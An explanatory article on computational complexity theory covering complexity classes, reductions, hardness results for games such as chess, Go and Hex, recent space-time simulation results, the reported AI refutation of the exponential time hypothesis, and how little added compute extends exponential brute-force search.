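# Computational complexity and the limits of what more computing power can buy

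## What makes a problem hard for every computer

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how that need grows with the size of the problem. It grew out of work by Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel in the 1930s on which problems a mechanical procedure can solve at all. In the 1960s, as digital computers spread, researchers found that many scheduling, routing and logic problems were solvable in principle but not in practice, because every known method took far too many steps. Computer scientists call such problems intractable. AI developers have since multiplied their compute, the number of elementary operations they use to train or run a system. If they keep multiplying it, will intractable problems become practical to solve?

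The affirmative answer is that developers can use a massive amount of compute in advance to train a good model, then use the model to search for solutions efficiently. Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, conjectured in his Nobel lecture that this is possible for any pattern found in nature. He argued in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026) that most natural things have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time, so a neural network should have something to learn. The sceptical answer is that, for some problems, the number of steps needed multiplies with every small increase in size, so even vastly more compute lets a machine solve only slightly larger problems. Adams (2026) concludes in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that such problems limit any problem solver, however clever.

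### Problems, instances and steps

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with infinitely many instances. "Is this number prime?" is a problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is one instance of it. An algorithm for a problem is a step-by-step procedure that stops with the right answer on every instance. Theorists mostly study problems with yes-or-no answers. They lose little by doing so, because anyone who can quickly decide whether there is a tour of certain cities shorter than a given length can find the length of the shortest tour by asking again with other lengths.

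The size of an instance, n, is the length of its description, so the size of a number is how many digits it has. A binary numeral of 60 digits fits on one line, yet it can denote a number greater than the age of the universe in seconds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out. Euclid's algorithm, which uses repeated division to check whether two numbers share a factor, needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit, or fewer than 100 for two numbers of this length. Trial division, which looks for a number's factors by testing every smaller number, may need about 10¹⁸ divisions. Each further binary digit adds a division or two to Euclid's method and doubles the work of trial division.

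The number of steps in Euclid's algorithm grows polynomially, meaning it stays below a constant times some fixed power of n. Trial division takes exponentially many steps, because each increase of n by one multiplies the number of steps by a constant factor. Theorists usually also count faster growth, such as 2 to the power of n² or n³, as exponential.

| Number of steps | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
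|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At n = 10, n³ and 2ⁿ are nearly equal, at 1,000 and 1,024. A machine that performs a billion steps a second takes about thirteen days to complete 2ⁿ steps at n = 50 and about 40 trillion years at n = 100, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The same machine completes n³ steps at n = 100 in a thousandth of a second.

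Exponential growth often comes from brute-force search, or trying every candidate. A travelling salesman who must visit n cities and return home has up to n! orders to compare (n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). In 1962 Richard Bellman published a faster method, which builds the best tour from the best partial tours in about 2ⁿ × n² steps. For 20 cities, that is about 420 million steps, compared with about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders to check by brute force. Each additional city still slightly more than doubles the number of steps.

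The difficulty of a problem depends on the best algorithm that exists for it, which may be better than any now known. According to Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the fastest known method for factoring on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps. That is far fewer than trial division takes, but it still grows faster than any polynomial. Much of the cryptography on the internet relies on the unproven conjecture that no much faster method exists.

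Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, partly because whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time hardly depends on the machine. A Turing machine, the simple model computer theorists use in their definitions, moves one cell at a time along a tape, while a modern computer can jump to any place in its memory. But a Turing machine can imitate a modern computer, and doing so at most cubes the number of steps, up to a constant factor. The cube of a polynomial is also a polynomial, so a problem that can be solved efficiently on one machine can be solved efficiently on the other. In this sense, a problem can be hard for every computer. Quantum computers are the main known candidate for an exception, because they can factor numbers in polynomial time. Another reason for the definition, as Aaronson notes, is that an efficient program that calls another efficient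 program as a subroutine is still efficient.

The convention that polynomial time means "fast" has obvious weaknesses. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, yet at n = one billion it needs only about 22,000 steps, whereas an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but infeasible even at n = 2. Some growth rates, such as n to the power of log n, fall between polynomial and exponential. Aaronson defends the convention on empirical grounds, arguing that among the algorithms people have found, polynomial time has matched "fast in practice" often enough for theorists to be comfortable equating the two.

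### The classes P, NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME

A complexity class is a set of problems that some algorithm can solve within a given limit on time or memory. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with a polynomial-time algorithm. One example is deciding whether a road map contains a route of at most ten kilometres from home to the station. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) lists shortest paths among the standard members of P, along with sorting a list and multiplying matrices.

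NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates this with a jigsaw puzzle. If the picture is missing or misleading, assembling the pieces may take a painstaking search, but anyone can see at a glance whether a finished puzzle is right. The finished puzzle is the short proof that the pieces fit. The definition doesn't require a short proof for "no" answers, and someone who claims that a set of pieces does not fit together may have no quick way to prove it. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an imaginary machine that can guess the proof, and not for "non-polynomial", as is commonly believed.

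Games lead to a larger class. In the word game Geography, two players take turns naming places. Each name must begin with the last letter of the one before, no name may be repeated, and a player who cannot continue loses. Given a list of n allowed places, the problem is to decide whether the player whose turn it is can force a win. If the list is Lima, Athens, Amsterdam and Madrid, and the game opens with Lima, the next player wins by choosing Athens, since no name on the list begins with S. Choosing Amsterdam would lose, because the opponent would reply with Madrid and no name on the list begins with D.

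This is easy to see with four names, but hard with hundreds. A record of one game that the first player won does not prove that the first player can force a win, because the opponent may have played badly. A proof needs an answer to every reply the opponent could make, then to every reply after that, so the full strategy can branch into exponentially many lines of play. No one knows how to shorten such proofs in general, so there is no reason to think that the problem belongs to NP. But solving it does not take much memory. A program can follow one line of play to its end, note who won, go back one move, erase what it no longer needs and try the next possibility. It stores only the current line of play, which is at most n moves long, and a marker for the alternatives that remain. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however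 long it takes. The typical PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game whose rules are easy to apply and whose length is at most polynomial in n.

Logicians write the same back-and-forth as a quantified Boolean formula, or QBF, which is a statement about true-or-false variables, each governed by "there exists" or "for all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a game between a Verifier, who picks the values after "there exists", and a Falsifier, who picks those after "for all". "For all x there exists y such that x or y is true" is true, because the Verifier can always make y true. Adding "and for all z, z is true" lets the Falsifier win by making z false. Deciding whether the Verifier can force a win is the standard problem of PSPACE, as the jigsaw might be for NP.

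EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. One example is checkers on an n × n board, without a rule that ends the game when neither player makes progress. Kings can move back and forth, so a game can last far longer than any polynomial in n, and the method of storing one whole line of play fails. A program can instead list all the positions, of which there are exponentially many, and work backwards from those in which a player has already won.

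P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside EXPTIME. If an algorithm can solve a problem in polynomial time, it can also check any "yes" in polynomial time by solving the problem itself. If a problem has short proofs, a program with polynomial memory can write down and check every possible proof, reusing the same space for each. A machine with m binary memory cells can be in only about 2ᵐ states, and if it returns to an earlier state it will loop forever, so a program that uses polynomial memory and eventually stops must do so within exponential time. "Inside" here allows two classes to be the same. For each neighbouring pair, it is an open question whether they are, although mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME.

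### Reduction, hardness and completeness

Complexity theorists compare problems by translating one into another. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. Anyone with a fast algorithm for Y can then solve X quickly by translating the instance and solving the result. A reduction from X to Y therefore shows that Y is at least as hard as X, ignoring polynomial differences in running time. It is easy to get this direction backwards.

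A short example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns logic into a problem about points and lines. The logical problem is whether one can choose truth values for p, q and r that satisfy three conditions together:

- p or q or r
- not-p or q or not-r
- p or not-q or not-r

Each condition can be drawn as a triangle whose corners are labelled with its three alternatives. A line also joins any two corners in different triangles that contradict each other, such as p and not-p. The new problem is whether one can pick three corners with no line between any two of them. Any such choice takes one corner from each triangle, so it satisfies every condition, and it never includes a contradiction. Here q, q and p work, so the conditions hold if p and q are both true. The same method works for a thousand conditions, and the drawing takes little time to make, so a fast algorithm for picking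 unconnected corners would also solve this kind of logical problem quickly.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. It is surprising that complete problems exist. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes a logical formula true, is NP-complete. In 1972, Richard Karp listed 21 NP-complete problems from several fields. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. QBF and Geography are PSPACE-complete.

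"PSPACE-hard" thus means "at least as hard as everything in PSPACE", so a PSPACE-hard problem may lie outside PSPACE. The halting problem, deciding whether a given program will ever stop, is PSPACE-hard, and Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it with any amount of time or memory. Chess on an n × n board is a less extreme example. According to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), researchers first showed that it is PSPACE-hard, and in 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved the stronger result that it is EXPTIME-complete. Unless PSPACE and EXPTIME are the same class, this generalized chess needs more than polynomial memory.

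To prove that a problem is complete for a class, one must show that it belongs to the class as well as that it is hard for it. For games, membership usually depends on how long play can last. *PSPACE-Complete Two-Color Placement Games* (2016) proves membership in one sentence, since all its games end after a polynomial number of moves. Demaine and Hearn's survey of such results, *Playing Games with Algorithms*, reports that checkers is EXPTIME-complete in its unlimited form and PSPACE-complete if the rules put a polynomial limit on the number of moves between captures. The complexity of Go depends on which rule against repetition is used. Go is EXPTIME-complete under the Japanese rules, but for other rule sets Demaine and Hearn could report only that it is PSPACE-hard and that exponential memory is enough to solve it.

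### Families of instances and the worst case

Each of these statements concerns a family of instances with no upper limit on their size. No single instance is PSPACE-hard. A single yes-or-no question can always be answered in one step, either by a program that prints "yes" or by one that prints "no", though we may not know which is correct. Any finite collection of instances also has a trivial algorithm, because a large enough table can contain all the answers. Checkers on an 8 × 8 board has finitely many positions, so in theory, as Demaine and Hearn remark, a machine can play it perfectly in constant time, though that time may be very long. Ordinary chess is also finite, so to obtain a hardness result, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein had to define a version with one king on each side and more pawns, bishops, rooks and queens as the board grows. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who disputes the sceptical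 answer, stresses that complexity theory describes how running time increases as inputs grow towards infinity.

A problem's difficulty also depends on which instances the family contains. In Hex, two players take turns filling the cells of a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can force a win from the empty board at every size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, because an extra stone never does harm in Hex, but the two players cannot both win. Nash's proof does not provide a winning strategy, and no one has found an efficient description of one for all sizes. Naming the winner from an empty board therefore requires no computation, since it is always the first player, but naming the winner from an arbitrary position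 partway through a game is PSPACE-complete.

The usual definitions measure the worst case within a family. The running time of an algorithm at size n is the largest number of steps it takes on any instance of that size, even if it is fast on all the others. A proof of hardness therefore rules out, at most, an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Average-case complexity instead measures typical running times, given how likely each instance is. The two measures can differ greatly. Hamilton and colleagues give the example of graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. No known polynomial-time algorithm works for every pair of networks, yet simple methods settle almost all pairs quickly.

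## What has been proved about PSPACE-hard problems, and what is conjectured

Brute-force search on quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) takes exponential time because the number of cases grows exponentially. It is not known whether every other algorithm for QBF must also take exponential time. Theorists have not ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm, although few expect one. They have ruled one out for generalized chess and checkers, and for Go under Japanese rules.

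### Brute force on three variables

One example is the formula "there exists x such that for all y there exists z such that x or y is true, and z equals y". In its game, the Verifier picks x, the Falsifier picks y, and the Verifier then picks z. A program can find the winner by taking the variables in order. It tries x as false and then as true, each time working out whether the rest of the formula is true. "There exists x" holds if at least one of these attempts succeeds. In each attempt, the program tries both values of y, and "for all y" holds only if both succeed. Once all three variables have values, the program checks the two conditions directly.

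| x | y | z = false | z = true | Does some z work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | fails | fails | no |
| false | true | fails | holds | yes |
| true | false | holds | fails | yes |
| true | true | fails | holds | yes |

If the Verifier sets x to false, the Falsifier wins by setting y to false. If the Verifier sets x to true, each value of y has a value of z that works, so the Verifier wins and the formula is true.

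The table covers 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each further variable doubles the number, so n variables give 2ⁿ. The program can skip some combinations. For example, if it finds that no z works when x and y are both false, it can skip y = true for that x, because "for all y" has already failed. But skipping does not stop the exponential growth. If a true formula has 100 variables and "for all" governs 50 of them, the program must try both values of each of those 50, so it checks at least 2⁵⁰ combinations (about 10¹⁵) even if its first guess for every other variable is right.

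Like the program for Geography, this one stores only the current line of play and a note of what it has tried, which for 100 variables takes a few hundred bits plus the formula. When the program moves on from x = false to x = true, it writes the new results over the old ones. Lance Fortnow (2025) notes in *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* that a computer can reuse memory but not time. A machine can therefore run for exponentially many steps in a small memory, but it cannot fill an exponentially large memory in polynomially many steps.

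A better algorithm would have to avoid the doubling. This is easy in the example because the Verifier can always make z equal to y, so z and its condition drop out, and x = true then settles the rest. The example can also be written so that each condition joins at most two variables or their negations with "or", and a linear-time algorithm exists for every QBF of that form. With three per condition, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. No one knows whether some method can find enough shortcuts to avoid the doubling in every such formula.

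### Games with no efficient algorithm

The proof that some games are intractable depends on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It states that a Turing machine with sufficiently more time can solve problems that no Turing machine can solve with less.

The argument resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. It uses the problem of deciding whether a program, given its own text as input, answers "yes" within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text. Running the program for 2ⁿ steps solves this problem in exponential time. Suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm also solved it. Then a program D could run that algorithm on its input and give the opposite answer. D would also run in polynomial time, so with enough padding added to its text, it would finish within 2ⁿ steps when given that text. D would then answer "yes" on its own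 text exactly when it does not answer "yes", which is a contradiction, so no such polynomial-time algorithm exists.

The problem therefore belongs to EXPTIME but not to P. Generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for this problem, which is impossible. J. M. Robson extended the result to Go in 1983 and to checkers in 1984. His Go result applies to play under the Japanese ko rule, which forbids a player from immediately retaking a stone to restore the previous position. None of these results depends on an unproved conjecture.

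They allow running times somewhat below 2ⁿ, because a reduction can produce an instance much larger than the original. If a reduction turned a problem of size m into a chess position of size m³, the lower bound for positions of size n would be only about 2 to the power of the cube root of n, which still grows faster than any polynomial.

The theorem also concerns a single program that handles boards of every size. One could instead use enormous compute in advance to build a separate, compact evaluator for each size, much as developers train neural networks. No one has proved that polynomial-size evaluators of this kind cannot exist, even for EXPTIME-complete games, but most theorists doubt they exist.

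The time hierarchy theorem gives no comparable result for games that are only PSPACE-complete, such as Hex and Geography. It implies that at least one pair of neighbouring classes in the chain from P to EXPTIME differs, but not which pair. If PSPACE equalled P, capping the length of checkers games at a polynomial number of moves would turn a provably intractable problem into an efficiently solvable one.

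### Trading time for memory

P and PSPACE differ if some problem can be solved in memory proportional to the input length n but not in nᵏ steps for any fixed k. For decades, researchers could prove only that some problems solvable in that much memory need about n log n steps on general machine models. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Ryan Williams, 2025) raised this bound to nearly n².

He did it by showing that memory is more powerful than theorists had thought. Any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine, which can move along each of its tapes separately, can run in memory of about √(t log t). John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant set the previous record, t / log t, in 1975. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old bound is about 25 billion cells and the new one about 6 million.

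Williams cuts the run into intervals of b steps and the tapes into blocks of b cells. The machine moves at most one cell along each tape per step, so in one interval it touches at most two neighbouring blocks on each tape. What happens in an interval therefore depends only on the machine's state when the interval began and the contents of the touched blocks when the machine last left them. These depend in turn on earlier intervals, so the dependencies form a tree with the last interval at its root, and the value at the root contains the answer. The tree has at most about t/b levels, and each value in it takes about b bits. Das (2025), in *Simulating time with square-root space*, notes from a talk by Williams, explains that the simulation tries every possible pattern of touched blocks because the correct one isn't known in advance. A wrong guess produces a failure signal that passes up to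 the root.

The obvious way to evaluate the tree is to follow one branch at a time and store unfinished results at each level. This takes b bits on each of t/b levels, or t bits in total, which saves nothing. In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz showed that all the levels can share the same few b-bit registers, with only about log b additional bits per level. The total is about b + (t/b) log b, which is minimized by choosing b near √(t log t).

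Cook and Mertz do this by computing in memory that is already full. Suppose that two cells contain numbers p and q, which the program will need later, and that it now has to find the product of two other numbers, x and y. It can add x to the first cell and y to the second, and subtract them again afterwards. Along the way it can form four products, which combine as follows:

(p + x)(q + y) − (p + x)q − p(q + y) + pq = xy

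The old contents cancel out, and both cells end up as they began. In a comment on *Ryan Williams strikes again* (Aaronson, 2025), Mertz describes the general method as recovering one value of a polynomial from its values at other points along a line, with the old memory contents setting the line's direction. The method takes more time because the program must compute x and y again each time it adds or removes them, and this repetition multiplies from level to level. Williams's simulation may take around 2 to the power of √(t log t) steps to reproduce a run of t steps.

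The lower bound on time follows from a hierarchy theorem for memory, by which a machine with sufficiently more memory can solve more problems. Suppose every problem solvable in memory n could be solved in n^1.9 steps. Williams's simulation would then solve all these problems in memory of about n^0.95, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. The same argument excludes every exponent below 2.

A quadratic bound is far weaker than a superpolynomial one. For an input of a million symbols, n² is a trillion steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. A simulation in memory t^(1/3) would raise the lower bound to nearly n³, and simulations in memory t^ε for every ε above zero would prove P ≠ PSPACE. The quadratic bound also doesn't apply to QBF. An extension to parallel machines would show that QBF needs more than linear time, but Das lists that extension as an open problem.

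A better algorithm for tree evaluation would not be enough to close the gap, because Williams's method would still have to store a block of b bits and keep track of t/b levels. Even if tree evaluation needed only logarithmic memory, the method could not get below about √t. Asadi and Cleve have since found an algorithm for tree evaluation that runs in polynomial time with nearly logarithmic memory (*Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, 2026), which improves the speed but doesn't change that limit.

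OpenAI took a different route in a manuscript it released in September 2026. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) reports that the manuscript simulates t steps of a one-tape Turing machine in about t^(2/5) memory, improving on the 1968 record of √t. A one-tape machine can imitate a random-access computer, which can jump to any place in its memory, by roughly squaring the number of steps, so t steps on such a computer fit in about t^(4/5) memory. Williams's theorem does not cover random-access computers in general. If the manuscript is correct, the hierarchy argument implies that some problems solvable in linear memory need nearly n^1.25 steps on these computers. The record for multitape machines is still the n² bound.

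### Why most theorists expect P and PSPACE to differ

If P equalled PSPACE, it would also equal NP, which lies between them. Researchers in many fields have spent half a century looking for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would have solved them all. Most researchers suspect that these problems are hard, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). P = PSPACE would be even stranger than P = NP, because every problem that can be solved in a polynomial amount of memory, even by an algorithm that runs for exponentially many steps, could also be solved in polynomial time.

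A record of failed attempts is weaker evidence than a proof, and theorists' intuitions about time and memory have been badly wrong before. Williams writes in the comments on Aaronson's post that he would not have believed that a computation of t steps could be done in even t^0.99 memory. He held back his result for months because he suspected a mistake. But the result supports the majority view, because if a given amount of memory is enough for more computation than theorists supposed, it is more plausible that some problems solvable in polynomial memory cannot be solved in polynomial time.

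Proving that P ≠ PSPACE is difficult partly because many proof techniques relativize, which means that they still work if every machine has access to the same oracle. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question of a certain kind in a single step. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem relativizes, since a program that simulates another can call the oracle whenever the other one does. If every machine has an oracle for QBF, polynomial-time machines can solve every problem in PSPACE. Machines with polynomial memory gain nothing from this oracle if their questions also have polynomial length, because they could already solve QBF by brute force. P therefore equals PSPACE with this oracle. This means that a proof of P ≠ PSPACE cannot work with every oracle, so it has to use a fact about computation that fails with some of them.

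Williams's simulation relies on a fact that does not hold for every oracle. He points out that with certain oracles, time and memory become equally powerful, which would make his theorem false. He adds that a restricted version still works if the questions to the oracle are short enough, and that no one is sure whether this is a barrier. Aaronson notes that a proof of P ≠ PSPACE must also fail when machines can query an algebraic extension of the oracle, which rules out many arguments that turn logic into polynomials. He thinks theorists have largely failed in their attempt to separate classes by characterizing everything that small circuits can compute. Part of the reason is the natural proofs barrier, which shows that many such arguments would also break widely trusted cryptography.

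### The exponential-time hypotheses

Even a proof that P and PSPACE differ would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for QBF. An algorithm that took n^(log n) steps could still exist, and it would be far faster than brute force. To argue that hard problems take exponential time, theorists need a stronger assumption, such as the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem in which each condition has three alternatives, needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 1. A 3-SAT instance is a QBF in which every variable falls under "there exists", so any lower bound for 3-SAT also applies to QBF.

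On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had refuted ETH. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic said that its model had reached an almost identical proof on the same day and that it too had used Lean. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are organizing an independent review, but they stress that their involvement is not a certification. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* and other papers from November 2026 treat the refutation as established, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still calls it a claim.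 Two machine-checked proofs make a logical error unlikely, but people still need to confirm that the formal statements match the companies' claims.

The new algorithms take about 2^(n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant were 1, a formula with a million variables would take about 2^224,000 steps instead of the 2^1,000,000 of brute force, and each further variable would add about 16 per cent to the time instead of doubling it. At a trillion variables, each further one would add about 11 per cent. The growth factor slowly approaches 1, which is enough to refute ETH, but the running times are still far too long to be practical. The real constants are also large. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) considers the related task of counting how many assignments satisfy each possible number of conditions, and calculates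 when the proven running time beats that of older methods. This happens at about 2^1016 conditions, or 10^306, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

The saving is so small that translating another problem into 3-SAT can cancel it. If the solution to a network problem must be connected, for instance, a natural translation uses about n log n variables, and the new method then takes longer than brute force on the original. The standard translation of a nondeterministic machine, a theoretical machine that can guess, has the same problem. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, found a way around it for multitape machines. They cut the run into blocks, as Williams does, try every pattern of movement between the blocks, and translate each pattern separately. This preserves the whole saving, so an ordinary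 machine can simulate t nondeterministic steps in about 2 to the power of t/√(log t) steps. But a nondeterministic machine only searches for something that exists, so the theorem doesn't cover QBFs that alternate many times between "there exists" and "for all".

The new algorithms do not refute a weaker hypothesis, Weak ETH, which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power of n^(1−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. Weak ETH would exclude a running time of 2 to the power of n^0.99, for example, whereas the new algorithms reduce the exponent only by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that Weak ETH is equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The paper also shows that reductions can still carry lower bounds from 3-SAT to other problems,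 with only a slight loss in the exponent. If Weak ETH is true, QBF also needs more than 2 to the power of n^(1−ε) steps, and P differs from PSPACE.

The refutation is stronger evidence about exact exponents than about P and PSPACE. ETH was a much bolder claim than P ≠ PSPACE, and it had prominent doubters. Williams told AFP that he felt vindicated because he had long been publicly sceptical (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Disproving P ≠ PSPACE would require reducing the exponent from nearly n to a multiple of log n, for formulas with unlimited alternation. The episode does show that AI systems can find better algorithms for problems that people have studied for decades, so the best known running time is an unreliable guide to how hard a problem is.

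### Checking that a strategy wins

Anyone who guesses a correct solution to a problem in NP can quickly prove that it is correct. For a 3-SAT instance with 100 variables, the solution is a list of 100 values, which a computer can check almost instantly. But for a QBF with 100 variables where the Falsifier and the Verifier take turns, a full winning strategy for the Verifier covers 2⁵⁰ lines of play, because the Falsifier makes 50 choices.

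Some strategies have short descriptions. In the three-variable example, the Verifier can follow the rule "make x true, then copy y". But a short rule is not necessarily easy to check, because the checker must make sure that no sequence of moves defeats it. One losing game is enough to show that a rule is bad, but there may be no quick way to prove that a good rule has no losing game. For the same reason, beating every human on a fixed board does not prove that a program's moves are perfect. If every winning strategy did have a short, easily executed description, then deciding any QBF would reduce to deciding whether some description beats all possible sequences of replies. A hundred alternations would then be no harder than one, up to a polynomial factor, and most theorists doubt this.

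A computer can nonetheless check such claims quickly if it can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that runs in polynomial time and can make random choices. The prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and must almost always fail to convince it of a false one. In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir proved that IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs, equals PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory.

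The proof turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "not A" becomes 1 − A, and "A and B" becomes A times B. "For all y" becomes the product of the values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "or" and "there exists" have similar translations. The whole formula becomes a number, which is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Leaving x unassigned gives a polynomial in x. In the three-variable example, this polynomial is x, which matches the table because it equals 0 when x is false and 1 when x is true.

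The prover first sends the checker the polynomial for the first variable. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 give the claimed result, then picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value at r. They repeat this for each variable, with further steps that keep the polynomials short, until every variable has a number and the checker can evaluate the formula without help. If the original claim is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so if the checker picks from a billion numbers, a wrong polynomial has at most a one in 100 million chance of escaping detection in that round. Over a thousand rounds, a dishonest prover has at most a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding.

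This does not put QBF in NP. The prover must commit to each polynomial before learning the next random number, so the prover and verifier cannot replace their conversation with a short written proof that anyone could check later. The prover must also compute the right polynomials, which combine exponentially many cases. This needs only polynomial memory, but every known prover that can do it for all QBFs takes exponential time.

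## How much larger a problem more compute can solve

Multiplying the compute multiplies the size of the largest instance a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, but only adds a fixed amount to that size for an exponential-time algorithm.

Suppose an algorithm takes cⁿ steps on an instance of size n, and a computer has just enough compute to run it. With k times as much compute, the computer can solve instances of a larger size m, where cᵐ = k × cⁿ. Taking logarithms gives m = n + log k / log c. If the algorithm instead takes nᵈ steps, then mᵈ = k × nᵈ, so m = k^(1/d) × n.

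If an algorithm's running time grows as 2^n, a millionfold increase in compute raises the largest n it can handle by about 20, the base-2 logarithm of a million. A brute-force search that could handle 50 variables can then handle 70, and one that could handle 500 can handle 520. If the running time grows as n^3, the same increase multiplies the largest n by 100, the cube root of a million, so an algorithm that could handle n = 50 can handle n = 5,000. These calculations apply to exact solutions, so the returns that researchers have measured in playing Hex well or predicting the shapes of proteins need not follow them.

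### What the growth of AI compute adds

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. A brute-force search whose budget grew at this rate could handle about 2.3 more variables each year, since log 5 / log 2 is about 2.3. Epoch AI puts the growth rate between fourfold and sixfold with 90 per cent confidence, which gives a gain of 2 to 2.6 variables a year. The whole increase since 2020, a factor of about 10,000, would add about 13 variables. For an n³ algorithm, the same increase makes the largest solvable instance about 22 times larger.

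The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a company used that much compute to check combinations of truth values instead, at one operation per combination, it could check every combination of 88 variables, because 2⁸⁸ is about 3 × 10²⁶. At a thousand operations per combination, it could cover 78 variables. With ten times the compute, it could cover 92 at one operation each.

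Using every AI chip in the world would not make the largest solvable problem much larger. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so in a year these chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁹ operations, enough for a problem with 98 variables.

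Even the gain of 2.3 variables a year may not last. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Most of the growth in compute has therefore come from higher spending, and on a fixed budget the gain would be only about 0.6 variables a year. Developers have also trained for longer, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI notes that once that share stops growing, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Sales of new computing capacity are growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the gain would be 1.3 variables a year.

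### Parallel search and constant factors

Brute-force search is easy to divide among many machines. With about a million machines, a programmer can give each one a different combination of values for the first 20 variables, which leaves it 20 fewer variables to search. This is the same gain that the first rule gives for a single machine a million times faster. Dividing the search does not reduce the total number of operations.

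Engineers can also make each step faster. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while their peak number of operations per second grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch figures reported by the Russian site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from improvements such as larger memories and faster connections between chips. A search program that ran 1.8 times faster could handle less than one more variable in the same time.

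Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that optimized code and specialized hardware can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude, and that if this allows an input two or ten times as large, the difference is hard to dismiss as slight. This is right for polynomial-time algorithms. If an algorithm takes n³ steps, a thousandfold speedup lets it handle an input ten times as large in the same time. But if it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same speedup adds only about ten variables. Doubling the input from 88 variables to 176 would require making each step 2⁸⁸ times faster.

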